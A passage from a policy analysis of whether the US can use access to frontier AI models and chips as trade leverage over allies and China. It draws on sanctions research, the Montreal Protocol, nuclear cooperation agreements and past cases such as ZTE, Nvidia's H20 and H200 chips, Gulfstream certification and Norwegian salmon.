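By the same figures, any one threat is short-lived. Foreigners could not freely use Mythos 5 in June, and by November anyone could download a model roughly as good. So a government can't get much by withholding one model. It has to threaten to keep an ally several months behind permanently, and keep up that threat with each new release.

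### The limits set by chips and data centres

Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Axios in June (*The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*) that Chinese models would be "an attractive back-up" for some uses, particularly open models that customers can run with relatively little risk. But he said no other country, including China, was close enough to the United States in chips or data centres to give the Trump administration second thoughts.

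Downloading a model costs nothing, but running it for a country's hospitals and banks takes a great many chips, and the best of those are also American designs. The French company Mistral, probably Europe's best hope of a frontier model, used 3,800 Nvidia processors to train a preview of its Mistral Large 4, according to EconoTimes' *EU Joins U.S.-Led Pax Silica* (2026). A country that replaces Claude with Mistral would still depend on American chips, over which the Commerce Department has older and legally much firmer powers than it has over models. In a dispute, the chips the country had already installed would keep running, which would protect it for some years, but it would have trouble buying more.

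A Chinese model would be the best back-up in a dispute with Washington, but it is also the one that allied security agencies like least, and many allied governments would hesitate to put it into a power company's network. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop cyberattacks, though it may resist hijacking better than other Chinese models do. Running the model on domestic servers keeps the data at home but doesn't rule out that someone has trained it to behave badly in rare situations.

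### What research on sanctions finds

Governments have long tried to change each other's policies by cutting off trade, mostly without success. The best-known count is *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott. They scored each episode since the First World War from 1 to 4 on how far the target did what the sender wanted, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more as a success. In the third edition, from 2007, 70 of 204 episodes (34%) succeeded. About half succeeded when the sender wanted only a modest change of policy.

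The political scientist Robert Pape thought even this was far too generous. The book's previous edition had counted 40 successes among 115 cases. Pape re-examined those 40 in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997) and accepted only five. Of the other 35, Pape concluded that 18 were decided by force or the threat of it, eight never led the target to concede, six were trade disputes rather than sanctions, and three were too unclear to judge. That leaves a success rate below 5%.

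Pape reasonably excluded trade disputes because he wanted to know whether sanctions could replace war. Excluding them makes less sense for model access, because a government that withholds a model until an ally repeals a digital tax is in something very like a trade dispute and is asking for a modest change. The success rate of about half that Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott found is therefore a better starting point than Pape's 5%, though the sanctions they studied often did more damage than the loss of one product would.

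Both counts also rely mostly on sanctions that became public. If a finance minister quietly drops a tax after hearing that clearance might otherwise be delayed, historians may not find out. Threats that work at once are the most likely to be missing from the data, so the true success rate of economic pressure could well be higher.

Drezner's *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999) fits this view less well, because it suggests that allies concede more readily than adversaries do. Drezner argues that a government facing an adversary worries that anything it gives up will be used against it in the next confrontation, and that giving in once will invite more demands. An ally expects few confrontations, so it can simply weigh the immediate harm of conceding against the harm of being sanctioned. The paradox of the title is that governments are nevertheless keenest to sanction their adversaries. Drezner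 tested the idea with statistics on past sanctions and with case studies. In one case, South Korea gave up its plan to buy a French plutonium extraction plant. It did so in 1976, after the United States threatened South Korea's nuclear financing and the wider relationship between the two countries.

The countries waiting for Mythos 5 were mostly allies. If Drezner is right, they are the most likely to make concessions for access, and the poor average results of a century of sanctions understate what Washington could get from them. South Korea was an extreme case because it had a hostile neighbour and American troops on its soil, and it could not replace that protection as it might replace a model, by downloading another. But Japan and Poland also depend on American forces, and both would take that into account when responding to a demand about a model.

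The mechanism can weaken with repeated use, however. Allies concede because they expect little conflict with the country making the demand, and each demand gives them reason to expect more conflict. Kerry wrote that the June order "brands allies as adversaries, moving them to do the same". If so, each success would make the next one harder, and a fourth demand could fail even if the first had succeeded.

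### What allied governments announced, and what they spent

The European Union had particular reason to be annoyed. It negotiated for weeks before Anthropic offered it access to Mythos in early June, then lost the offer days later because of the Commerce Department's letter, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for tech sovereignty, called the cutoff "another wake-up call". Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told reporters that "it is never a good idea to have one option".

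Much of what allies did about AI that summer came before the order, though commentators have tended to treat all of it as a response. The Commission proposed its technological sovereignty package on 3 June, nine days before Lutnick's letter. The package consists mainly of two draft laws, one on chips and one on cloud computing and AI, along with an open-source strategy and an energy roadmap. On 8 June the British company Cosine signed up BT, HSBC, BAE Systems and others to build Lumen Sovereign, a British frontier model trained on the Isambard-AI supercomputer (Constantin, *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model*, 2026). The same day the British government announced a sovereign computing strategy and £1.1 billion for the chip industry (Computer Weekly, *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment*, 2026). Kerry counted some 135 sovereign AI projects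 with government money in 46 countries, and few of those can have started in the 18 days of the ban. The order may still have sped up these efforts.

Very little of the European money has been spent yet. In late July the EU's supercomputing agency invited companies to bid for up to seven "gigafactories", very large data centres for AI. The Commission expects up to €10 billion of public money to bring in at least €20 billion of private investment. The agency will choose the winners in early 2027, and the data centres should start operating within 18 months. The Commission hopes for agreement on its cloud and AI law at the end of 2027. The Dutch government's *Franco-Dutch tech dialogue* (2026) records that in September France and the Netherlands promised "bankable projects, investment commitments" and closer links between European buyers and suppliers, but it includes no sums.

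Britain has moved faster, on a smaller scale. The UK Sovereign AI Fund has £500 million to invest in British AI companies, and in October the chancellor announced £60 million more. In November the fund made at least one relevant investment, in the chip designer Fractile (Cabinet Office, *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*, 2026). On 8 December the government said it had "delivered" more than £300 million over six months for chip start-ups, hardware research and skills (Cabinet Office, *Over £300 million of investment delivered in six months to reindustrialise Britain*, 2026). That total may include grants awarded but not yet paid.

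Britain's October package also shows that the country is far from giving up American AI. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the country must not "rely entirely on technology built overseas". Yet HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) advertises up to £200 million in credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for a new biosecurity laboratory, more than three times the new money for the Sovereign AI Fund. If Washington restricted the two companies' models again, part of the laboratory's work would have to stop.

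### Asking to be let in

While making these announcements, the same governments were trying to get closer to the American system. The Commission's first public reaction to the order was that the controls "should not be discriminatory" (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). This request for equal treatment suggests that the Commission wanted Europe to remain a customer.

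At the Group of Seven summit in June there were attempts to renegotiate a "trusted partners" scheme that would give certain countries access to the most advanced models. Chatham House expected American allies to "jockey for access" and other countries to fear falling behind. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that strategic partners should be "included in the process", so that they could apply similar standards to the technology and not have controls imposed on them. He was offering to help run the restrictions in return for exemption from them. Countries had access to compete for, because Anthropic had planned to give Mythos to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

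The Europeans' decision to join Pax Silica is the hardest fact to reconcile with the idea that the order drove allies away. Washington launched the supply-chain pact in December 2025, and Germany, the Netherlands and Greece joined along with the EU in late June, according to Evertiq's *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (2026), which cited the Financial Times. The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica* noted that the timing was awkward, because Brussels had announced a fortnight earlier that it wanted to depend less on foreign suppliers.

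France had called the Pax Silica pact colonisation, and sceptics worried about the EU's freedom to run its own export controls and screen foreign investment. Germany, Italy and the Netherlands firmly supported it and wanted a united front towards Washington, according to Euronews' *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'*. The Commission checked with the US State Department and reported that the declaration was a political statement with no legal force, which presumably made it easier to sign.

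A non-binding signature is a small concession, and the EU had its own reasons to want secure supplies of chips and minerals. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the pact as a contribution to Europe's tech sovereignty. Brussels Report's *EU joins US-led Pax Silica initiative* (2026) recounts that Andrew Puzder, the US ambassador to the EU, welcomed the signature by recalling the trade framework the two sides had built over the past year. He was being courteous, not setting a condition, but his remark shows that American officials see technology and trade as parts of one relationship.

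### Exit, hedging or accommodation?

Allied governments have not moved hospitals and ministries off American models or stopped asking for Mythos on any significant scale, as they would if they were leaving. Use of Chinese open-weight models surged in June, but Axios attributed this to customers trying to cut costs.

Allies are hedging. They accommodate Washington a good deal while the alternatives to American technology remain unbuilt, but they have not dropped their own projects. A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs at the Canadian AI company Cohere, told Axios that governments were concluding that they would join Pax Silica, Washington's pact, use American technology where they could and "build around what we can't". Cohere sells one of the alternatives and would like this to be true, but it fits the evidence well. Some countries hedge more boldly. Kazakhstan's government said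 that the country had joined Pax Silica in June, and three weeks later it was among the founders of a Chinese-led AI organisation in Shanghai.

Allies' hedging only partly supports the view that the lever is weak. Allies have good substitutes for everyday uses, so Washington would probably fail if it offered access to an ordinary chatbot in exchange for a change to a tax law. Their substitutes for cyber defence are much poorer, and Drezner's work suggests that they would be fairly willing to make concessions. The planned European data centres might not start running until the second half of 2028, according to the agency's timetable. Until then, American officials would have more bargaining power than this view allows, but each time they used it they would give allies a stronger reason to finish building.

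## The view that safety rules need trade pressure behind them

The economist Scott Barrett, who studies environmental treaties, has argued for years that international rules fail when countries lose nothing by ignoring them. If that is also true of AI, Washington could use its control over models and chips to make other countries safer as well as the United States. It could offer access to governments that test models, guard them against theft and stop dangerous releases. This would put much the same pressure on those governments as demanding a tax cut in return for access.

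### Why countries stay out

A country that stays out of a safety agreement still benefits from the restraint of those that join. Economists call this free riding, and Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, treats it as a central weakness of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. The United States never ratified Kyoto and lost no trade as a result. Canada ratified it and promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but by 2005 its emissions were about 30% above that target, and its government later gave up on reaching it, also without losing any trade.

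Barrett contrasts this with trade law. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization ruled against them. The EU prepared tariffs on American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a battleground state in the 2000 presidential election. The EU tariffs were due to start in December 2003, less than a year before the 2004 election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the EU tariffs were due to start.

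A numerical example shows what a trade restriction can add. Suppose ten countries can each adopt a safety rule that costs the country 4 units and gives every country, including itself, 1 unit of protection. If all ten adopt it, each gains 6. But whatever the others do, a country that drops out saves 4 and loses only 1, so none adopts it. Now suppose the countries that adopt the rule stop trading certain goods with those that don't, and each broken trading relationship costs both countries 1 unit.

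| How many of the other nine have joined | Join, no restriction | Stay out, no restriction | Join, with restriction | Stay out, with restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0 | −12 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | +3 | −6 | 0 |
| 6 | +3 | +6 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | +6 | +9 | +6 | 0 |

*Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) concludes that linking trade to a shared benefit such as a stable climate produces, at best, a coordination game, in which each country's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. Without a trade restriction, a country in the paper's game always does better by staying out. With the restriction, joining is better if more than six others have joined and worse if fewer than six have. So trade pressure can hold a large agreement together, but a few countries that use it alone may mostly hurt themselves.

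### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 committed its members to cut their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Members had to ban imports of these chemicals from non-members starting in 1990 and exports to them starting in 1993. They also agreed to stop importing listed products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners, from non-members. A country that stayed out would therefore lose its foreign suppliers of CFCs and many of its customers for the goods that used them. South Korea, which exported both cars and refrigerators, joined in 1992, probably in part to keep those customers.

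According to Barrett, trade restrictions in an environmental treaty can deter countries from staying out and can stop leakage, where factories in non-member countries take over the business that members give up. Stopping leakage makes the threat of restrictions more believable because it gives members their own reason to carry it out. Members of the Montreal Protocol, for example, had reason to keep out cheap refrigerators from countries that had not given up CFCs.

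The negotiators also set the treaty to take effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it. By the time the trade bans began, staying out already meant losing access to most of the market.

Trade was not the only reason countries joined. In 1990 the members set up a fund of $160 million to help poorer countries, with another $80 million if China and India joined, and both had joined by mid-1992. Chemical companies also found substitutes for CFCs fairly quickly. Barrett (2009), in *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty*, credits the treaty's success to credible sanctions, good compliance rules and a clear goal. The treaty had 170 members when DeSombre's *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* called participation near universal, and every UN member has since joined. It is hard to say how many would have joined without the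 trade bans, but the bans at least removed the reward for staying out.

### Nuclear fuel in return for inspections

American companies cannot export reactors or reactor fuel to a country until its government has signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States. Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act sets out nine conditions for these agreements, most of which Congress tightened in 1978. A partner without nuclear weapons must let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect all its peaceful nuclear activities. It must promise not to use what it buys for explosives or any military purpose, and it needs American consent to enrich or reprocess the material or pass it to anyone else. If it tests a nuclear device or breaks its inspection agreement, the United States can demand the material back. The president must send each agreement to Congress, and the text is public.

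In 1963 the United States agreed to supply fuel for India's Tarapur power station, near Bombay, for 30 years. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and in 1978 Congress required existing customers to accept inspections of all their nuclear facilities or lose their fuel after a grace period. India refused. President Carter sent more fuel in 1980 over the objections of the American nuclear regulator, and the Senate upheld his decision by two votes. In 1982 the two governments agreed that France would take over the supply. The United States had enforced its rule, but India still had fuel for Tarapur and kept its uninspected facilities. Indian officials also complained, with some reason, that Washington had changed the terms halfway through the contract.

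American pressure achieved more in Taiwan, whose six power reactors were of American design and ran largely on fuel enriched in the United States. In 1988 a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist defected with evidence of secret weapons research. Washington demanded that Taiwan close the research reactor involved, and Taiwan did so within months. Taiwan also relied on American arms, so its leaders had to worry about losing those as well as fuel.

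### How the AI restrictions of 2026 compare

In both arrangements, one government threatens another with an economic loss for not complying. But both demands address the danger behind the threat. A country that gives up CFCs does less damage to the ozone layer, and inspections make it harder to turn imported fuel into a bomb. Such threats are also more believable than a threat over a tax, because carrying them out reduces a danger to the government that made them.

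The security conditions that Commerce Secretary Lutnick set in June were of this kind, but they applied to a company, Anthropic, rather than a country. Nobody has reported that he or any other official told Canada which vetting or testing rules would get its hospitals access to Mythos 5. The US government used its power to change a developer's behaviour and made no visible attempt to raise safety standards in allied countries.

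The terms were also much less open. A foreign ministry that wants American reactor fuel can look up the nine conditions, but officials shared the August framework for AI models only with participating companies. Nuclear agreements also deal with dangerous technology, yet governments publish what a partner has to do.

Under the Montreal Protocol, a country could be sure that complying would end the trade restrictions. Even a non-member could be exempted from the trade bans if the members found that it met the limits and had submitted its data. The nuclear rules were less dependable, as India found. The American record on AI is also mixed. Lutnick lifted the June controls once Anthropic had made its commitments, but most foreign organisations waiting for Mythos 5 had no published condition to meet.

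The members of the Montreal Protocol had also bound themselves to its rules, whereas American developers can legally decline review and the framework leaves out open-weight models. Washington therefore has little basis for accusing other countries of free riding.

The free-rider argument is also hard to use against allies. A country free rides on AI safety when its developers release dangerous models that developers elsewhere hold back, but Canada and Japan mostly use frontier models built in other countries. A careless Canadian bank could let a criminal or a spy use a restricted model, which would justify demands about vetting and computer security, but not much else. China's developers are the ones who could undo American restraint, especially by publishing a model's weights. One such release could be enough, whereas a small country that kept using CFCs would have added only a little to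 the damage.

### Proposals to tie chips to safety rules

The plan closest to the nuclear model comes from Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) begins with national rules for models trained with very large amounts of computing power. Governments could require risk assessments, approval in advance, reports on how data centres are used, and checks before release. An International AI Agency would certify each country's rules. Under a companion treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, a country without certified rules could not import advanced chips.

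As written, the plan has the features that made the older arrangements tolerable: the demand concerns the same danger as the restriction, the standard is known in advance, and certification restores access. In practice, much would depend on who ran the agency. If American officials could block a certificate for their own reasons, a country might face a long delay because of its digital tax.

Robert Trager and colleagues had proposed more broadly in 2023 that countries also refuse to import goods made with AI in places without certified rules. That would be much harder to enforce. Barrett warned that carbon border taxes would be hard to administer because officials would have to work out the emissions behind each product. It would be at least as hard for customs officers to tell whether a factory had used an uncertified model to design a washing machine. A ban on selling advanced chips is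 closer to the ban on CFCs because it covers a few identifiable goods.

The US government came close to such a policy in January 2025 with the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule. Countries outside a group of 18 favoured partners faced a national cap of roughly 50,000 advanced chips. The White House offered to double the cap for governments that signed an agreement with Washington on export controls, technology security and clean energy. The first two conditions would have made it harder for chips to reach China. The clean energy condition may have been worthwhile, but it was unrelated to that goal, and officials included it even though the rule was public and had a serious security purpose.

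Critics doubt that the nuclear comparison holds. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that governments can restrict access to AI much less easily than access to nuclear technology. A Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) article defends the comparison because advanced models need specialised chips just as bombs need enriched uranium or plutonium. Each is partly right, since governments can control the sale of chips and access to hosted models, but not open-weight models after their release. An agreement based on chips would therefore have to influence developers before they released the weights.

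The American offer would also have to appeal to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they could buy under licence, while China tried to build its own supply (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026). Asia Times (2026) found a consensus among Chinese commentators that further American curbs would only speed up this effort. Bessent thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind, so an offer of something better than the H200 might still tempt Beijing, though it would lose value as China's own chips improve.

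### Trade disputes and the US–China dialogue

In July 2026, trade pressure looked more likely to keep China out of safety talks, although the free-rider argument assumes that such pressure will bring governments in. The United States and China were planning talks on AI risks for September, the first of Trump's presidency to focus on the subject. American officials then accused the Chinese company Moonshot of training its Kimi K3 model on the output of Fable 5. Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions, and the Commerce Department was investigating whether Chinese developors had obtained American chips illegally. BNN Bloomberg's *As AI grows more powerful, a U.S.-China feud threatens safety efforts* (2026), a Reuters story of 24 July, reported that analysts feared the dispute would wreck the talks. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group said that Chinese retaliation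 could "scuttle" both the dialogue and Trump's September meeting with President Xi Jinping, depending on how many companies Washington punished and how. Beijing was already considering whether to restrict foreigners' access to Chinese models.

The talks went ahead anyway. China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue during trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that after Xi's visit to Washington that week, the two governments announced a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. They planned another round for November, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

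Triolo's warning may still have been sound, since it was about retaliation for sanctions, not for a threat of them. But the dialogue also continued after 16 November, when the Commerce Department further limited China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Three days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and, by Bessent's account, agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement. A trade dispute does not have to end safety talks when both governments want them to continue.

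The results have been limited, however. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said before the Shenzhen meeting that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. It is unclear whether they did, or whether the planned November round took place as a separate meeting. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that, by the end of the month, neither government had explained how the military pledge would work. Nothing announced so far obliges a developer in either country to hold back a dangerous model.

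The lack of strict common rules probably has more to do with Trump's opposition to regulation than with trade disputes. He had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, and in Shenzhen he rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). More pressure on China would not have produced strict common rules that Trump did not want.

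Holding the first dialogue inside the trade negotiations was practical because officials from both countries were already meeting regularly, but it also meant that the next tariff dispute could disrupt the dialogue. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two countries' trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. If they let it lapse, they may have to move the AI talks to another forum.

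## Whether other safety and security reviews have been traded for concessions

In July 2025 the Commerce Department agreed to allow exports of a restricted computer chip to China, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said this was part of a trade deal. Eleven months later Lutnick signed the letter that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models. Theory can explain why a government might trade a security decision for something else, but showing that governments do so requires past cases. This section takes them from export controls, aircraft certification and food inspection. In each case, if the evidence about the danger didn't change before the decision did, something other than the danger probably caused the change.

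### The ban on supplying ZTE

In April 2018 the Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment. ZTE had sold equipment containing American components to Iran and North Korea (Bushell-Embling, 2018, *US formally overturns import ban on ZTE*) and had then broken its 2017 settlement over those sales. The ban was meant to enforce export law. Without American parts, ZTE suspended most of its business within weeks.

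In May 2018 President Trump announced that he was working with President Xi Jinping to get ZTE back into business, and wrote that this was "reflective of the larger trade deal we are negotiating with China". The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. lifts ban on ZTE* (2018) called lifting the ban a key Chinese demand. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross went to Beijing for trade talks in early June and announced a new settlement with ZTE days after returning. His department lifted the ban on 13 July.

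Nobody had cleared ZTE in the meantime. The company did, however, have to pay a $1 billion penalty, put another $400 million in escrow and, according to the law firm Thompson Hine (2018), replace its entire board and senior leadership. The Commerce Department (2018) described the penalties and compliance measures as the toughest ever imposed in such a case. Officials could therefore say they had exchanged a ban for closer supervision, which is relevant to whether ZTE would break the law again.

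It is also unclear what Washington got from Beijing in return for lifting the ban on ZTE. China dropped a trade case against American sorghum in May, but the first big round of tariffs between the two countries began a week before the ban ended in July. Later that month, the American chipmaker Qualcomm abandoned its purchase of its Dutch rival NXP because Chinese regulators had still not approved it. The Senate had voted in June to restore the ban, but the measure was dropped in negotiations with the House. The ZTE episode is good evidence that a president will intervene in a security case for the sake of trade talks, but weaker evidence that the two governments agreed to a specific exchange.

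### Nvidia's chips and China's magnets

The evidence of an exchange is much stronger for the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with earlier American limits on sales to China. In April 2025 the Commerce Department told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 there. The stated reason was that the chip might end up in a Chinese supercomputer, and the restriction was to last "for the indefinite future", according to Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* (2025). In July the government assured Nvidia that it would grant the licences.

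China had meanwhile restricted exports of rare earths, which are used in magnets that American carmakers and arms manufacturers need. "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets," Lutnick said of the H20 (Malay Mail, 2025). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 control "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London", the sites of two rounds of trade talks.

Bessent also gave the technical reason that Huawei and other Chinese companies already had an equivalent chip, so the control would only cost Nvidia sales. That would be a proper ground for lifting a security restriction if officials had learned it after April, but they did not say they had. In a letter to Lutnick published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2025), Representatives Raja Krishnamoorthi and Gregory Meeks argued that the administration had misled the public either when it imposed the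 control or when it lifted it.

It seems more likely that officials imposed the control for security reasons and later found it useful in trade talks. That would also reconcile Lutnick's remark with what Kessler, the head of BIS, had told the House in June 2025. Kessler said the bureau imposes controls after assessing national security and foreign policy, and he denied approving any to gain leverage in trade talks. A restriction on foreign access to a frontier model could likewise be imposed for security reasons and later become a bargaining tool.

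The episode also affects how much weight official denials deserve. In June 2025 Bessent told Congress there was no "quid pro quo" with Beijing, and cited the H20 control as proof that the administration was strict. A month later he said the United States had used the same control in bargaining. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, thought allies would now wonder why they should impose their own controls on sales to China "when the U.S. is prepared to trade them away".

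### A share of the revenue

In August 2025 Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. In December Trump announced a second deal, which would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a considerably better chip, in return for 25%. Analysts had told Fortune (2025) that the first deal was a one-off that came out of the trade negotiations.

The government carried out this promise in two steps. On 13 January 2026 the Commerce Department replaced its presumption against such exports with case-by-case review, subject to security requirements, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). A day later Trump put a 25% import tariff on the H200. The new rule required a laboratory in the United States to test each chip before it went to China, so the chips had to enter the country, where the tariff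 applied to them. JD Supra's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* suggests that this arrangement may have been a way round the legal ban on charging for export licences.

Some of the conditions did concern security. Exporters had to certify that military-linked companies would not get the chips, and total sales to China could not exceed half of the sales to American customers. But *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, judged the safeguards almost entirely unenforceable, because a Chinese buyer could pass chips on or rent them out over the internet. The cap still allowed China nearly 900,000 H200s or their equivalent, over twice what its own factories were expected to make that year. Officials could also change the rule at any time.

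A payment to the Treasury does nothing to keep a chip away from the Chinese army. The revenue share is therefore a clear example of an unrelated condition on a security approval, though an American company was paying, not another government. It shows that officials in charge of a security review were willing to set such a condition publicly.

The money has been slow to arrive. Chinese customs officials told agents that H200s could not enter the country, and in July 2026 *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that more Chinese buyers had licences but hardly any chips were moving. Sales then reached $2.4 billion in one quarter before Nvidia stopped shipping, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026). A quarter of that would be about $600 million. In November, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments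 despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) noted that Nvidia had left Chinese data centres out of its next forecast. A government that charges for clearance may find that the other side prefers to go without the product.

### The truce of November 2025

The next exchange involved a new American rule. A foreign company on the Commerce Department's trade blacklist could often keep buying through a subsidiary with a different name. On 29 September 2025 the department closed this gap by extending the restrictions to any business at least half owned by blacklisted companies. On 9 October China, also citing national security, announced new controls on rare earths that covered even foreign-made products containing tiny amounts of Chinese material. Trump then threatened an extra 100% tariff.

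Trump and Xi reached a deal in South Korea on 30 October. The United States suspended its rule on affiliates for a year from 10 November, and China suspended its October controls for a year. The White House listed both suspensions in its account of the deal. Nobody suggested that blacklisted companies had stopped using subsidiaries, so the reason for the American rule still applied when it was suspended.

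It would be odd to call this American coercion. The United States did make a security rule depend on an unrelated concession, but the concession was that China end its pressure on American manufacturers, which it had begun partly because of the rule. China could claim to have forced the United States to drop a security measure. A government that negotiates over its security rules in trade talks gives the other side a reason to attack them, which endangers the reviewing government as well as the countries under review.

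### Canadian aircraft and Gulfstream jets

China is a rival, and one might expect Washington to treat allies more gently. The aircraft dispute of 2026 suggests otherwise.

The country where an aircraft is designed certifies it first. Other countries usually accept that decision after a check of their own, but they may refuse or ask for more data. On 29 January Trump complained that Canada had wrongly refused to approve the G500, G600, G700 and G800 business jets made by the American company Gulfstream. He wrote that the United States was "decertifying" all aircraft made in Canada, including the Global Express jets of Gulfstream's rival Bombardier, until Canada approved the Gulfstream jets. He also threatened a 50% tariff on Canadian-made aircraft if Canada did not approve them.

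More than 5,400 Canadian-made aircraft were on the American register, but White House officials soon said the threat covered only new aircraft, according to Lethbridge News Now's *Canada green-lights latest Gulfstream business jets after Trump tariff threat* (2026). Even this narrower threat looked legally doubtful. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, can revoke a certificate when safety or the public interest in air commerce requires it, according to Faust's *Canadian aircraft decertification* (2026), but no official had reported a fault in the Bombardier jets.

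Canada did have a technical concern about two of the Gulfstreams, the G700 and G800. Water dissolved in jet fuel can freeze on a long, cold flight and block the flow to the engines. Britain's aviation regulator, the CAA, warned in a paper that the loss of thrust could lead to a forced landing. Gulfstream had not finished full-scale tests of how the two jets would handle this ice. The FAA approved both anyway, on a temporary exemption that runs to the end of 2026, and European and British regulators made similar allowances. Transport Canada objected in the European regulator's consultation. One proposed precaution was to drain water from the tanks every day, and Transport Canada replied that draining does not remove dissolved water.

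This objection cannot explain everything. Gulfstream had American approval for the G500 and G600 by 2019 and applied to Canada about six years before the dispute (Lynch, 2026, *Transport Canada Certifies Gulfstream G700 and G800*). Transport Canada had not published what evidence it wanted or when it expected to decide. Regulators have had good reason to check each other's work since the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, but a six-year check without a public explanation was bound to look like protection for Bombardier.

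Canada approved the G500 and G600 on 15 February and the G700 and G800 on 23 February, less than four weeks after the threat. The American exemption for fuel icing was still open, and the final tests were not due until the summer. Transport Canada gave no specific reason for the earlier delay. In AvBrief's *Canada Certifies Gulfstream G700, G800*, a spokesman described a normal process of independent checks, and the certificates covered only individual aircraft then on their way to Canada, with more to follow as Gulfstream sold them. For the G500 and G600, AvBrief's *Canada Certifies G500, G600 With ‘Additional Requirements’* reports nine flagged areas on the official data sheet, including stall warning and the fuel system. Canadian engineers may therefore have got what they needed through conditions on each aircraft.

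Transport Minister Steven MacKinnon denied interfering. But in early February the transport department had said that it wanted to protect safety "while maintaining market access on both sides of the border", according to Bloomberg's *Canada Seeks to Resolve Gulfstream Dispute After Trump Threat* (2026). Market access is a trade ministry's concern, so a safety regulator that mentions it is probably aware of the threat. American pressure seems to have sped up the decision. Outsiders cannot tell whether it also lowered the standard, which is a problem for anyone who relies on the certificate.

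The approvals let the White House claim a win, according to Bloomberg's *Canada Greenlights All Gulfstream Jets After Trump Threats* (2026), and Washington carried out neither threat. But the concession brought Canada little relief. Trade talks collapsed on 21 August, and on 7 September Trump posted that Bombardier could no longer sell in the United States unless it built its aircraft there (PBS NewsHour, *Trump threatens Canadian jetmaker Bombardier despite its extensive U.S. footprint*, 2026). He also accused Canada of having blocked Gulfstream, although Canada had approved all four jets seven months earlier. In BNN Bloomberg's *Fact check* (2026), John Gradek of McGill University disputed the charge of protectionism and attributed the delays to a rigorous process.

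Trump dropped the second threat in October because of Bombardier's American jobs, not because of anything Canada did. The company employs about 1,500 people in Wichita, Kansas, where a Republican senator faced a hard re-election campaign. "Now I find out they have a presence here," Trump said, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Trump drops threats against Canadian jet maker Bombardier, citing U.S. jobs* (2026). Bombardier's American workers protected it better than Canada's concession had. A foreign bank waiting for an American model has no such workers to protect it, but the developer that wants to sell to the bank does.

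### Norwegian salmon

Governments have had much more practice inferring unstated demands from Chinese food inspections. In October 2010 the Norwegian Nobel Committee awarded the Peace Prize to Liu Xiaobo, an imprisoned Chinese dissident. Norway's parliament appoints the committee, but the government does not choose the winner. China froze diplomatic contacts, and from early 2011 its inspectors tested imported salmon more strictly for bacteria, disease and drug residues. The rules formally applied to every country, but Norwegian fish waited longest, and fresh salmon spoils quickly. China opened its market to Scottish salmon in January 2011.

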